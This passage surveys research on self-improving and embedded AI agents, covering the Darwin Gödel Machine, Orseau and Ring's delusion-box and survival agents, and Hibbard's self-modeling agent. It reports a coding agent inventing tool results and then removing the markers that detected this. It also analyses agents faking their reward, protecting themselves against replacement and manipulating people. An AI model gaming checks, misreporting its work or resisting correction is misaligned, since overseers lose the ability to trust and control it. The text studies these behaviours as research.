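In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the loop to fix a fault in the language model. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as plain text instead of running the tool. For example, it might write that all the tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, they had the program record special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, some for avoiding such imitations and some for using tools.

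Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. Its code no longer recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the model could still invent results without the check detecting them. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without tampering with the check. The checking code was hidden from the agents during these edits, and Zhang and colleagues found that such gaming happened more often when it was visible.

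This resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which changes the register that counts its wins instead of winning games. But the robot does so because it predicts a higher score. The edit that produced agent 114 replaced the markers with a tidier format for the records, and the edit alone can't show whether the parent predicted the effect on the check. The loop selects for score, so it would have favoured the result either way. Requiring proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine whose utility function was the same score could have proved that removing the markers was an improvement.

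### Successors in 2026

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Its system therefore chooses parents by an estimate based on the scores of all their descendants. Under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value instead of an estimate could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. According to the survey *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7 per cent on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task instead of between rounds of testing.

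In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and the agents cannot edit it. The method also benefits from the test and the editing both being programming, since getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at changing its code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, called a hyperagent, which can edit both.

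The new system did about as well as the old one on Polyglot and better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Some hyperagents added a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed. These additions still helped when the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. But in the main experiments the agents could not change the language model, the tests or the rule for choosing parents, and Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

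### Imposed and chosen change

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit themselves because the outer program sends them a request to do so. That request is generated by a prompt for one detailed plan to improve the agent's coding ability. The outer program also controls which agent makes the change, when it does so and whether the result is kept. If the same agent receives a bug report about someone else's project, it works on that instead. The set-up doesn't require the agent to want its descendants to score better, or even to predict that they will.

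The loop is therefore closer to animal breeding than to the self-improvement Omohundro describes. It shows that language models can make useful changes to the programs that run them, which affects how dangerous a system with its own reasons for self-improvement could be. But it is not evidence that an agent chose to modify itself as a means to its goals. Hyperagents don't provide that evidence either, because they too are instructed to modify the code. An agent that can read its own program has part of a self-model, but to choose self-modification as a means to its goals, it must also compare its prospects with and without the change.

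The Gödel machine makes that comparison. Its designers impose the search for rewrites, but the machine makes a rewrite only after proving that it raises expected utility. It may even delete the search procedure if searching is no longer worthwhile. By this standard it chooses its self-modifications, but only in theory, because nobody has made the full design practical.

To find an agent that chooses to improve itself as a means to another goal, researchers could give an agent an ordinary series of tasks and leave its code editable without telling it so. If the agent spent time improving itself when 100 tasks remained but not when one remained, that would suggest it was weighing the benefit to later tasks. AI models helped to build their successors in 2026, but where developers assigned that work, it is not evidence that a model chose to build a better successor as a means to some goal of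 its own.

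## Orseau and Ring's agents whose code the environment can change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an outer program decides which version of an agent runs next. Laurent Orseau, of AgroParisTech in Paris, and Mark Ring, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, asked what happens when the whole environment makes that decision. Their agents choose actions much as AIXI does, but their code is part of the environment, where people, accidents and other machines can change it.

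In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent rewrite its own program but let the environment only read it. In a companion paper from the same year, Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the program. These agents can therefore lose their program, which gives them a possible reason to protect themselves. They have no reason to acquire more computing power, because an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the program.

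### How such an agent can die

In the writable version, the agent outputs an action at each step, along with a description of the program it would like to run next. The environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run, which may differ from the one the agent described.

The environment returns the agent's program as part of what the agent observes, so the agent needs no separate self-model. The model that predicts what the camera will show also predicts which program will control the agent. This makes it a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense, since the agent's current utility function is used to judge what the new program will do.

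The agent dies when its program is replaced by one that does not pursue its utility function. Percepts continue to arrive, but the new program responds to them. In Martin and colleagues' account of AIXI, by contrast, death means that the percepts stop.

If the environment can read the agent's program but not change it, the agent dies only when it replaces that program itself. Orseau and Ring examine this case using an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered a higher reward than it could earn any other way, but must make itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action.

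Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and expects a reward of 0.7 a step, or 70 in total. The gambit offers it 1 a step, or 100 in total. A utility maximiser accepts if it is sure the offer is genuine. If a false offer would leave it with nothing, it should accept only when the chance of the offer being genuine is above 70 per cent. As with AIXI, dying is a mistake only if it lowers the agent's total reward.

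### Five agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau compare agents that differ only in their utility functions and horizons.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives, from 0 to 1 | A fixed number of steps, all weighted equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once | Each step of delay halves the value |
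| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | As for the reward-seeker |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more possible worlds its history has ruled out | A single step, a fixed distance ahead |
| Survival | 1 if its program is still the original one, otherwise 0 | As for the reward-seeker |

Orseau and Ring first give every agent except the survival agent a delusion box and assume that nothing can damage the agents' programs. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent can send it a small program that changes the incoming observation however the agent likes. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any shortcut an agent might find in practice, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

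The reward-seeker can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It has to learn that the box exists, so whether it tries this depends on P, the probability it gives to there being a box. If it tries, it can expect at least P × 1. If it doesn't, and its average reward without the box is r, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. This generously assumes that it would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The first amount is larger when

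P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that there is one, but if r is 0.9, it may wait until it is 91 per cent sure. It could well start earlier, because the generous assumption makes waiting look better than it is. For example, an agent that would earn 0.5 by waiting, whether or not there is a box, should try the box once P passes 50 per cent.

The goal-seeker can use the box to show itself a false success. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, so if faking success takes three observations and really succeeding takes ten actions, its threshold is only 2^(3−10), or about 0.8 per cent.

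The prediction-seeker sets the box to produce something easy to predict. The lower a hypothesis's starting probability, the more wrong predictions the agent needs before it is convinced, roughly one more for each halving. Suppose the worlds with a box have a combined starting probability of 1/8, and the true world, which is one of them, has 1/1,024. The agent then becomes convinced that there is a box after about three errors, well before the ten or so it needs to learn how the true world works.

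The knowledge-seeker has the opposite incentive. Its utility is minus the combined starting probability of all the worlds that still fit its history. It cannot get that probability below 1/8 if it looks only at what it has told the box to show, but it can bring the probability down towards 1/1,024 by watching the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently.

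Ring and Orseau compare the other agents with drug users, but the comparison fits some better than others. The reward-seeker can fake its reward and still see everything else, while the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their view of the world to achieve their objectives. Searching for proofs would not prevent any of this, because, as Ring and Orseau point out, a Gödel machine could use the box too.

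### When a reward-seeker acts only to survive

So far these agents have risked nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau next let the environment overwrite the agents' programs, and argue that the best reward-seeker then behaves exactly like the survival agent. Their argument covers a case where only two programs can ever control the agent, its own or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0.

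1. While its own program is in charge, the best reward-seeker sets the box to show a reward of 1, because anything less would be a worse choice.
2. When the simpleton is in charge, the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly those steps when the original program is in charge, which is how the survival agent's utility function works.
4. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they value every action equally.

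An invented example shows how much difference the box makes. A robot has ten steps left. In an open workshop it earns a reward of 0.7 a step for honest work, but after each step there is a 0.1 probability that someone replaces its program with the simpleton. In a locked room that probability is only 0.01, but the robot gets little done and earns 0.3 a step. The table gives the robot's expected total utility.

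| Agent | Open workshop | Locked room |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker without a box | 4.56 | 2.87 |
| Reward-seeker with a box | 6.51 | 9.56 |
| Survival agent | 6.51 | 9.56 |

The robot accepts the danger when it has no box, because the work brings it reward. Once it has the box, it can get the maximum reward anywhere, so it can only do better by staying in charge longer. The rest of the world then matters to it only as a source of threats or protection.

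The argument holds only if there are just two possible programs, the agent already knows its true environment, and it can fake its reward without losing the information it needs to avoid danger. The most fragile condition is that the simpleton must not leave the box showing 1. If it did, the result would be the Simpleton Gambit again, where the reward-seeker expects 10 in either room and is indifferent to being replaced, while the survival agent still locks the door.

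Ring and Orseau think the result generalizes, and that real reward-seekers with access to such a box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also consider it reasonable to assume that an agent still learning about its environment would come to behave the same way, but they offer no proof. AIXI tends to underestimate danger more the longer it survives, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, although they give proofs where they can. The argument for the two-program case is close to a proof, but the extension to real agents is a conjecture.

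The survival agent can stop exploring, even though it has to know about dangers to avoid them. Ring and Orseau describe a world where action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it, while action 1 is harmless. The agent already has the maximum utility while its program is intact, so action 0 could help it only by revealing something about later threats. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to this kind of world, it never takes action 0 again. It would then not find out if the deletions stopped, or if action 0 became the only way to escape some new danger.

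The other agents have to balance survival against their other aims. The goal-seeker may hide, remove threats or negotiate so that it can use the box safely, or it may pursue its goal in the world if that is safe enough. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because watching for danger means receiving observations that it may fail to predict.

The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, since a simpleton would learn nothing, but it does not become a survival agent. Ring and Orseau simplify the argument by replacing the knowledge-seeker with an agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent must be intact to be surprised, but it could survive for a long time in an empty locked room and learn almost nothing, so it has reason to leave. Its self-protection is instrumental, and it will risk its program if it expects to learn enough.

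Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may therefore be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They make a good case that such an agent would be harder to distract with false rewards. But its utility function gives no weight to people, so it would have no reason to avoid an informative experiment that harmed them.

### Memory that the environment can alter

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring also consider agents whose program is protected but whose memory the environment can alter. They begin with agents that, like most people, do not suspect that anyone has tampered with their memories.

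Such an agent can still detect some forgeries in its record. It can work out what it would have done after each recorded observation, and if the record contains an action it would not have taken, the record is false. But a false record can also pass this test. Suppose the environment repeatedly lets the record grow by ten steps, deletes the last five, and changes the latest remaining observation. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken. After 1,000 steps the agent remembers only 500, and the environment has altered its memory 100 times.

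A reliable watch would reveal the missing steps, but not a complete false record of the right length. To write such a record, the environment has to predict what the agent would have done in some other world. Orseau and Ring argue that this is possible for reward-seekers and prediction-seekers, because in some worlds these agents settle into a routine that a program can compute. The environment could prepare one record of a world that always shows 0 and another of a world that always shows 1, then switch between them at every step. The knowledge-seeker never becomes predictable like this, so they argue that the environment can fool it only a finite number of times. They admit that their argument doesn't rule out some simple rule that the environment might use to turn a true record into a convincing false one without predicting the agent.

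Hibbard thinks an agent with no trustworthy memory is in a hopeless situation, and that it is more realistic to assume some memory is secure. The agent could keep a secret key there and use it to calculate a short code for everything it stores elsewhere. If someone changed the stored data without knowing the key, the code would no longer match. Hibbard points out that protecting the secure memory would then be an instrumental action. This follows only if the agent accounts for tampering, so Orseau and Ring's unsuspecting agents would see no reason to protect that memory. Orseau and Ring also observe that encryption helps only in worlds that let the agent write to its own memory.

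Orseau and Ring do prove one result about altered memory, which is that an agent that acts at random can outperform a deterministic one. For example, an agent might face a keypad with four keys in an environment that resets its memory after every failure. The environment records which key the agent presses at the second step, and from then on gives a reward of 1 only for a different key. A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its memory is the same, so it presses the same key forever and never receives any reward. An agent that presses keys at random receives the reward three-quarters of the time.

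The paper gives the random agent's average reward as 1 divided by the number of actions, and Hibbard repeats that figure. For the environment the proof describes, it should be 1 minus that fraction. The two figures are equal when there are only two actions, and the theorem holds with either one.

Hibbard compares this result with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player can lose every round. In his software experiments, two agents learned to predict each other using tables that grew when they won and shrank when they lost. Over a wide range of settings, one agent ended up with all the table space and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable. Acting at random can therefore help an agent with less computing power than its opponent protect the resources it has.

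An agent that knows its memory may be false faces a different difficulty. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do after its next memory state. But it will not know then what came before, so it will have to consider every past that could have led there, including its own earlier choices. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by treating all possible sequences of past actions as equally likely. Suppose the agent finds twenty 1s in its memory and can press either 0 or 1. If the environment copies the agent's actions into its memory, the agent must have pressed 1 twenty times in a row, which has a chance of about one in a million, whereas an environment that always writes 1s would certainly produce this memory. The agent should therefore strongly favour the explanation that the environment always writes 1s, unless it already thought such an environment very unlikely. Orseau and Ring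 concede that there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

### An agent that the environment computes

All these agents still rely on the infinitely fast computer outside the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes it in two steps. The first, called space embedding, puts the agent's program and memory inside the environment. This alone means that no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent, some environment reads its program and gives it a reward of 0 at every step, while giving every other agent 1.

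Orseau and Ring then let the environment run the program as well. In their example, the world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and its utility is 1 at every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy it. The agent's cells follow the same rules as all the others, so if the agent takes too long to work out where a glider is heading, the glider hits it.

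In this framework, actions and observations are no longer separate from the agent. There is only a sequence of states, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each of which is whatever the environment has made of the agent by that step. The value of a sequence is:

V(π₁ … πₜ) = the sum over all possible next states πₜ₊₁ of ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁ … πₜ) × [γₜ₊₁ × u(π₁ … πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁ … πₜ₊₁)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces a particular next state, u is the utility function, and γₜ₊₁ is the weight given to that step. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the largest value among all programs up to a certain length. Orseau and Ring need the length limit because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the starting program, and the agent may grow later.

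Unlike Hibbard's basic equations, this formula takes a maximum only once, when someone selects the starting program. After that, the environment determines what happens.

Suppose two starting programs fit within the limit. One sits still, and its heart has a 0.9 probability of surviving each step. The other dodges gliders, which raises the probability to 0.99. Over the next three steps, with no discounting, the first is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 and the second 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 2.94, so the second is better. The same calculation covers resources. If a program rebuilds its own hardware and then computes faster, ρ includes the effect, and the program's value rises if the extra speed helps.

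The calculation therefore accounts for vulnerability and limited resources, but the agent doesn't have to. Orseau and Ring point out that the utility function is part of the definition of V and may not appear in the winning program, and that whoever selects the starting program makes the real choice. The dodging program might predict its own destruction, or it might follow a fixed rule, as the robot vacuum cleaner does when its battery runs low. Hibbard's condition then applies to the programmers' calculation, and the agent's self-protection is not evidence that it has a self-model.

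*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that uses a similar framework to choose its next version. Unlike AIXI, this agent has to treat its later versions as part of the environment and be confident that they will behave well. If it tries to prove this, it runs into the Löbian obstacle. Giving it an axiom that lets it trust successors with the same proof system creates another problem.

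Suppose the agent's goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. It reasons that if it does not press the button now, its next version will either press it or find a good argument that a later version will, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Orseau and Ring's formula would give the procrastinating program a value of zero, because ρ describes what really happens. The paradox affects an agent inside the world that must trust its own future reasoning to reach its conclusion.

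Fallenstein and Soares report a partial solution that uses an infinite sequence of proof systems. Each system can prove that anything the next one proves is true, but only for a limited class of claims, such as that the AI does not destroy the world before a given step. With suitable discounting, claims about total utility belong to this class, so the agent can justify rewriting itself any number of times.

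Hibbard calls the framework elegant and accepts that it can express any way of embedding an agent in its world, but he has a more basic objection, which is that it provides no way to obtain the probabilities ρ. In the example above, the figures 0.9 and 0.99 were given. An ordinary agent can estimate such figures by comparing possible models with its history of actions and observations. Orseau and Ring's framework has no similar procedure because it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. They admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in.

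Orseau and Ring do suggest, for an earlier agent in the same paper, that ρ could weigh all computable environments as AIXI does, adjusted for everything people already know. That would define the probabilities, so Hibbard's objection is slightly too strong in principle. But nobody could compute them, and the programmers would need them before the agent took its first step. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter similarly think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Hibbard instead proposes an agent that uses its own past results to estimate how much a change to itself would be worth.

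## Hibbard's agent that learns a model of its own performance

An agent with four gigabytes of memory cannot work out in advance exactly what it would do with eight, because the calculation may need all eight. It could simulate the larger machine slowly, but its environment would change before it finished. Hibbard raises this difficulty in section 8.4 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Real agents can only approximate his equations, so more computing power would bring their choices closer to the best ones. But an agent cannot use the equations to estimate how much closer.

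The equations cannot represent upgrades or damage to the agent. An upgrade would improve its environment model and lengthen its lists of possible actions and observations, and damage would do the opposite, but the agent calculates every future step using its present model and lists.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard suggested that an agent's environment model should include a model of the agent's own implementation. His later proposal requires only that the agent record how well things went after each of its past actions and learn to predict that result from the action. The agent can then discover that it gets better results with more memory, without understanding how memory helps. Hibbard calls this a self-modeling agent.

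### From past results to the next action

Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), gives the simplest version of the calculation. Suppose the agent has taken t actions. For each past action aᵢ, it adds up the utility it has received since then:

w(i) = [u(hᵢ) + γ × u(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(t−i) × u(hₜ)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Here hᵢ is the history up to step i, u is the utility function, which gives a number between 0 and 1, γ is the discount factor, and w(i) is the value action i turned out to have. Dividing by 1 − γ^(t−i+1) scales up a short record as if utility would continue at the same average level forever. If the agent has received 0.7 a step since the action and γ is 0.9, w(i) is 7 whether the action was 3 steps ago or 300. The book misprints one exponent in this formula, but *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the correct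 formula.

The agent then treats these values as observations and puts them into a new history, h′, next to the actions they belong to:

h′ = (a₁, w(1), a₂, w(2), …, aₜ, w(t))

Next, it looks for the program that best explains this history:

q = the program with the largest P(h′ | q) × 2^(−|q|)

P(h′ | q) is the probability that program q produces these values in response to these actions, and |q| is the program's length in bits. As with AIXI, each extra bit halves a program's weight, but this agent keeps only the best program.

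Finally, the agent uses q to value each action a that it could take next:

v(a) = the sum over all possible values r of P(r | h′a, q) × r

P(r | h′a, q) is the probability, under q, that action a will have value r. The agent takes the action with the largest v(a).

The agent needs to look only one action ahead, because each w(i) already includes what the agent went on to achieve with whatever hardware and abilities it then had. The agent in an earlier section accepted a blow to the head because it assumed it would still choose well afterwards. A self-modeling agent that had once suffered such a blow would have a record of the poor results that followed.

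Hibbard sees no circularity in an agent that models itself this way. The agent learns from a limited record with limited resources, so its self-model is only approximate and need not contain a perfect copy of itself. He notes that predicting value from actions alone would be like learning a video game from the score without seeing the screen, so the book adds a version in which the program also receives the agent's ordinary observations.

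The recorded values change as more results come in, which matters for any purchase that pays off late. Suppose an agent earning 0.5 a step installs a processor, earns nothing for two steps, and then earns 1 a step. With γ at 0.9, carrying on without the processor is worth 5. The recorded value of installing it is 0 after two steps and 4.5 after four, so an agent that judged the purchase then would wrongly conclude that it was a mistake. The recorded value rises to 5.4 after five steps and eventually approaches 8.1.

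### Should the agent buy more memory?

Suppose a self-modeling agent has spent long periods with 1, 2 and 4 units of memory, and its average utility per step was 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. It can now buy more memory to bring its total to 8 units, but installation would take one step, during which it would get no utility. The agent has learned from earlier upgrades how long installation takes, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

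A short program that adds 0.1 to the average for each doubling of memory fits the record. It predicts an average of 0.8 with 8 units. Staying at 4 units is worth 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7, while buying is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent buys. If installation took two steps, buying would be worth only 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, and the agent would refuse. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would accept up to 13 steps of installation.

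An agent that treated its performance as fixed would value the purchase at 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and refuse it even when installation took one step. The self-modeling agent's calculation includes the effect of its limited memory, so it meets Hibbard's condition and acquires resources.

Three results are not much evidence, though. A program that also adds 0.1 for each doubling but stops at 4 units, perhaps because the agent's task never needs more, would fit the record equally well. If it is one bit longer than the first program, it has half the weight. An agent that averaged the two would expect 0.9 × (⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 7) = 6.9 from buying, and would refuse. Hibbard's agent ignores the second program and buys. Hibbard argues in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) that in a finite universe an agent with a single program does as well as one that averages over many. That may be true once the agent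 has seen enough, but here the two agents choose differently. If the purchase disappoints, the record will include that result, and the agent can make a better choice about 16 units.

Hibbard gives chess as a real example of such a pattern. Ferreira found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Someone could use that relation to predict how well an improved program would play before building it. But Ferreira could compare many search depths, while an agent early in its life may have made only a few upgrades.

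The memory example also works only for an agent that approximates its own equations, because only such an agent can learn that better approximations improve its results. Finding q exactly takes a finite amount of computation, unlike AIXI's calculations. One candidate program simply lists the recorded values, and no longer program can score higher, so the agent can stop its search at that length. But if the list takes 1,000 bits, there could be more than 10^300 programs to check. An agent that could check them all would choose equally well with any amount of memory, so its record would show no benefit from upgrades and it would have no reason to buy more memory for its own calculations. Hibbard accepts that the example depends on approximation, and describes the need for approximation as the reason for the whole framework.

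As a practical approximation of his self-modeling agent, Hibbard cites the program that the AI company DeepMind built to play Atari video games. In the interview with MIRI, he explains that both agents learn the expected value of an action. The Atari player predicts the game score from the latest screen, while the self-modeling agent predicts utility from its entire history. The comparison supports the idea that a program can learn the value of actions from experience without planning ahead. It offers less support for the idea that an agent can learn the value of gaining resources or protecting itself, because none of the Atari player's actions could enlarge or damage the computer it ran on.

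### Practice with upgrades and damage

An agent that has never been upgraded has no record of what upgrades do. Hibbard therefore proposes three stages. In the first, a separate agent learns a model of the world but takes no actions, while other, safer systems act for it. The self-modeling agent takes over in the second. Its designers force it to undergo upgrades and damage, and to take actions that protect it, so that it can learn how each affects its results. In the third, it is free to choose its actions, including upgrading and protecting itself.

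Forcing the upgrades has another advantage, which Hibbard doesn't mention. If the agent had always added memory just as its work became easier, it could not tell from its record whether the memory or the easier work had improved its performance. Designers who add memory at arbitrary times make the two causes easier to separate, much as an experiment would.

The second stage cannot include the agent's destruction, because a destroyed agent records nothing. What the agent learns about destruction therefore depends on how the designers stage lesser injuries. Suppose each forced injury stops the agent for three steps, after which engineers repair it and it returns to earning 0.7 a step. With γ at 0.9, an injury is then worth 0.729 × 7 = 5.1, compared with 7 for staying unharmed. If using a shield meant losing four steps of work, that option would be worth only 4.6, so the agent would refuse the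 shield even if going without it meant certain destruction and a true value of 0. The engineers who staged harmless accidents for AIXI also risked making it less cautious.

The agent would learn more from damage that nobody repairs. If engineers cut its memory from 4 units to 2 and then to 1, its utility would fall by 0.1 each time. Extending this pattern gives a utility of 0.4 at half a unit and 0 at 1/32 of a unit, so the agent could infer, without experiencing it, that losing nearly all its memory would be disastrous. This works for gradual harm but not for a falling anvil, which does no damage until it lands.

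The formula for past values makes this worse because it scales up every record as if the agent's utility would continue forever. An action that kills the agent 50 steps later therefore looks harmless until the agent dies. Hibbard removed the assumption that the agent will be there to choose at every later step, but the scaling brings back a similar assumption about the agent's results.

An agent could get around this by learning from what happens to others. In the 2015 paper, Hibbard has a single program predict both the agent's observations and its values. Shorter programs get more weight, so one rule that explains how upgrades affect all machines should get more weight than separate rules for the agent and everyone else. The agent could learn about anvils in the same way, from those that land on other machines. The book's version partly loses this advantage because, for reasons related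 to random choices, it uses separate programs for the world and for the agent's values. The program for values no longer has to explain what happens to anyone else.

Designers could also supply the missing knowledge. Hibbard suggests giving the agent's programming language built-in functions for known physical, biological and social processes. Only the call to such a function, not its definition, would count toward a program's length. Calling a built-in rule that destroyed computers earn nothing might take two extra bits instead of ten. The program would then keep 1/4 of its weight instead of 1/1,024, and a little evidence could make up for that loss. But the agent's caution about death would then come largely from its designers.

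The forum discussion *World-models containing self-models* raises a related problem for any system that learns to predict results directly. If a property of the agent's own code affects the result, the agent can't learn this until it runs that part of the code. For example, a self-modeling agent with a fault that appears only above 8 units of memory would not learn about the fault until it had bought 16 units. An agent with an integrated model could instead examine the code and work out what it would do.

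### Matching pennies

An agent may also need more computing power because a rival has it. Hibbard began working on matching pennies several years before the self-modeling agent. In his version, the predictor wins a round if the coins match, and the evader wins if they don't. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) proves that for any limit on computing time, some predictor eventually wins every round against any evader that stays within the limit. The same is true with the roles reversed. The winning player simulates every possible opponent, so it needs far more computing power than the player it beats.

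His software experiments tested whether something similar happens between players with modest resources. Each player has a table of recent sequences of play, with counts of what its opponent did next. The size of the table measures the player's computing resources.

In the program as printed in the book, each player starts with 276 of a possible 1,364 table entries, and the loser of each round gives 8 entries to the winner. A player that gets 35 rounds ahead has therefore taken everything its opponent started with. On average, each player makes a random move once every 100 rounds.

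One player tended to end up with all the table space unless random moves came often enough to give the loser some wins. Rapid growth in the total table space also prevented one player from taking it all. The loser's defeat was permanent partly because a player with nothing useful in its table always makes the same move, which is very easy to predict. Hibbard notes in the program's comments that such a player could get back into the game if it moved at random instead.

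The simulation therefore gives good evidence that a small lead in computing power can grow until it is decisive, provided both players are predictable. It is not evidence that agents seek computing power, because the tables are enlarged by the rules of the game, not by the players' choices. But an agent that had a record of such contests and could buy table space would have learned a reason to buy it.

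The agent would also have learned a reason to be unpredictable. Hibbard gives the self-modeling agent the extra option of choosing its action at random. When it does so, the record of values includes only that the choice was random, not which action came up. Against a successful predictor, heads and tails would both have a history of losing, while the random option would have won about half the time, so the agent would choose it. The model of the world records only the action, not that it was chosen at random, because an opponent sees only the action. The book needs two separate programs because these records differ.

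The random numbers must be private and truly random, because a sufficiently powerful opponent could learn to predict numbers that a computer generates by formula. The two sides do not have to be equally likely. Hibbard's rule draws a possible value for each action from the model's predictions, with extra weight on high values, and takes the action with the highest draw. As written, the formula divides 0 by 0 if the model is certain that some action is worth exactly 0. Hibbard also suggests that the special option may be unnecessary, since the agent might learn to find a random source and keep the results secret.

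### Making harmful actions lower utility

An agent that can learn what raises its later utility may seek other things besides memory. Hibbard's program for the board game Othello, written in 1980, improved greatly after he let it calculate the number of moves it had available minus the number its opponent had. The program learned how much weight to give this difference, and after that nobody in his department could beat it. People playing against it often had only one or two legal moves left.

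He expects advanced agents to find many actions of this kind. They might spy on people, make laws or financial products too complicated for people to follow, or encourage users to fall in love with them. He thinks these actions are too numerous and too subtle to list and guard against one by one. He instead proposes a utility function that reflects human values, so that actions people strongly dislike lower the agent's utility.

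Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only purpose is to calculate pi, and which might destroy humanity to get more computing power. Its utility function counts digits and gives no weight to people. If the function instead increased with people's health and well-being, taking resources that people needed would lower it, so the agent would not take them to get more computing power. The machine in the worked example left its shield off for the same reason.

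People can't write their values down accurately, so Hibbard wants the agent to learn them statistically. He compares this to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of text did better than programs that followed linguists' rules. The agent builds a model of each person, shows the modelled person a simulated future, and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It then combines everyone's ratings with a curve that gives more weight to improvements for people who give low ratings.

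In the 2012 paper, Hibbard argues that every sane person would give human extinction a rating close to the minimum. The combined utility would then be close to the minimum too, so no instrumental action would cause extinction. He draws the same conclusion about anything a large majority of people abhor, although he writes that he "cannot offer a proof" that the agent avoids all unintended behaviour.

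The argument is strongest for disasters that nearly everyone would rate badly, and much weaker for harm to a few. Suppose an action raises some people's ratings from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers one person's from 0.5 to 0. With a simple average, six winners outweigh the loser. With the curve 3x − x², which has the shape Hibbard requires, it takes seven winners. A steeper curve would require more, and people might also give a low rating to a future in which someone else suffered. But the remedy only weighs harm against benefits and doesn't rule it out. It also relies on the agent having learned the ratings correctly.

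An agent that seeks high ratings can also get them by changing the people who give them, either by making those people easier to please or by creating new people who are. To prevent this, Hibbard compares how people as they were before an action and people as they became afterwards rate the same events. If the earlier people rate the events at 0.4 and the later people rate them at 0.7, the increase came from a change in the people. The agent then records the action's value as 0 and learns to avoid similar actions.

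Hibbard offers three versions of this test. The strictest allows no increase at any later time, while the others use the average change or the trend. Under the strict version, if people become easier to please next year for reasons unrelated to the agent, every action before then fails. The strict version would also penalise teaching someone to enjoy music, yet Hibbard expects a good AI system to educate people and welcomes the resulting change in their values.

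The human-values remedy also explains why Hibbard keeps decisions about resources and self-protection out of the agent's fixed program. A built-in rule, like the robot vacuum cleaner's docking rule, applies however much it harms others. A powerful agent with a built-in rule to gather resources might take them from people, and one with a built-in rule to protect itself might disable people as a precaution. If the agent instead chooses these actions for their expected utility, the harm to people counts against them, and the agent can choose a better action. Hibbard therefore has a practical reason to insist that gathering resources and self-protection are actions and not drives.

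### What Hibbard cannot prove

The agent is supposed to keep its designers' intentions as it grows. Hibbard's Proposition 8.1, under which an ideal agent never chooses to change its policy, does not apply to it. He lists four assumptions behind the proof that the self-modeling agent breaks:

- It only approximates the action with the highest expected utility.
- It values actions by learning from the past instead of applying its policy to imagined futures.
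- The environment can change it by means other than its observations.
- It sometimes chooses at random.

The last of these seems the least serious, because the agent chooses at random only when it expects to gain from it. To address the first, Hibbard proposes estimating the agent's errors and keeping it from acting until they fall below a set limit. This may not be enough, because Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent with a small permitted error can adopt a policy that works well at first and collapses later. Their theorem covers agents of a different design, but it gives a reason to keep measuring the errors after release.

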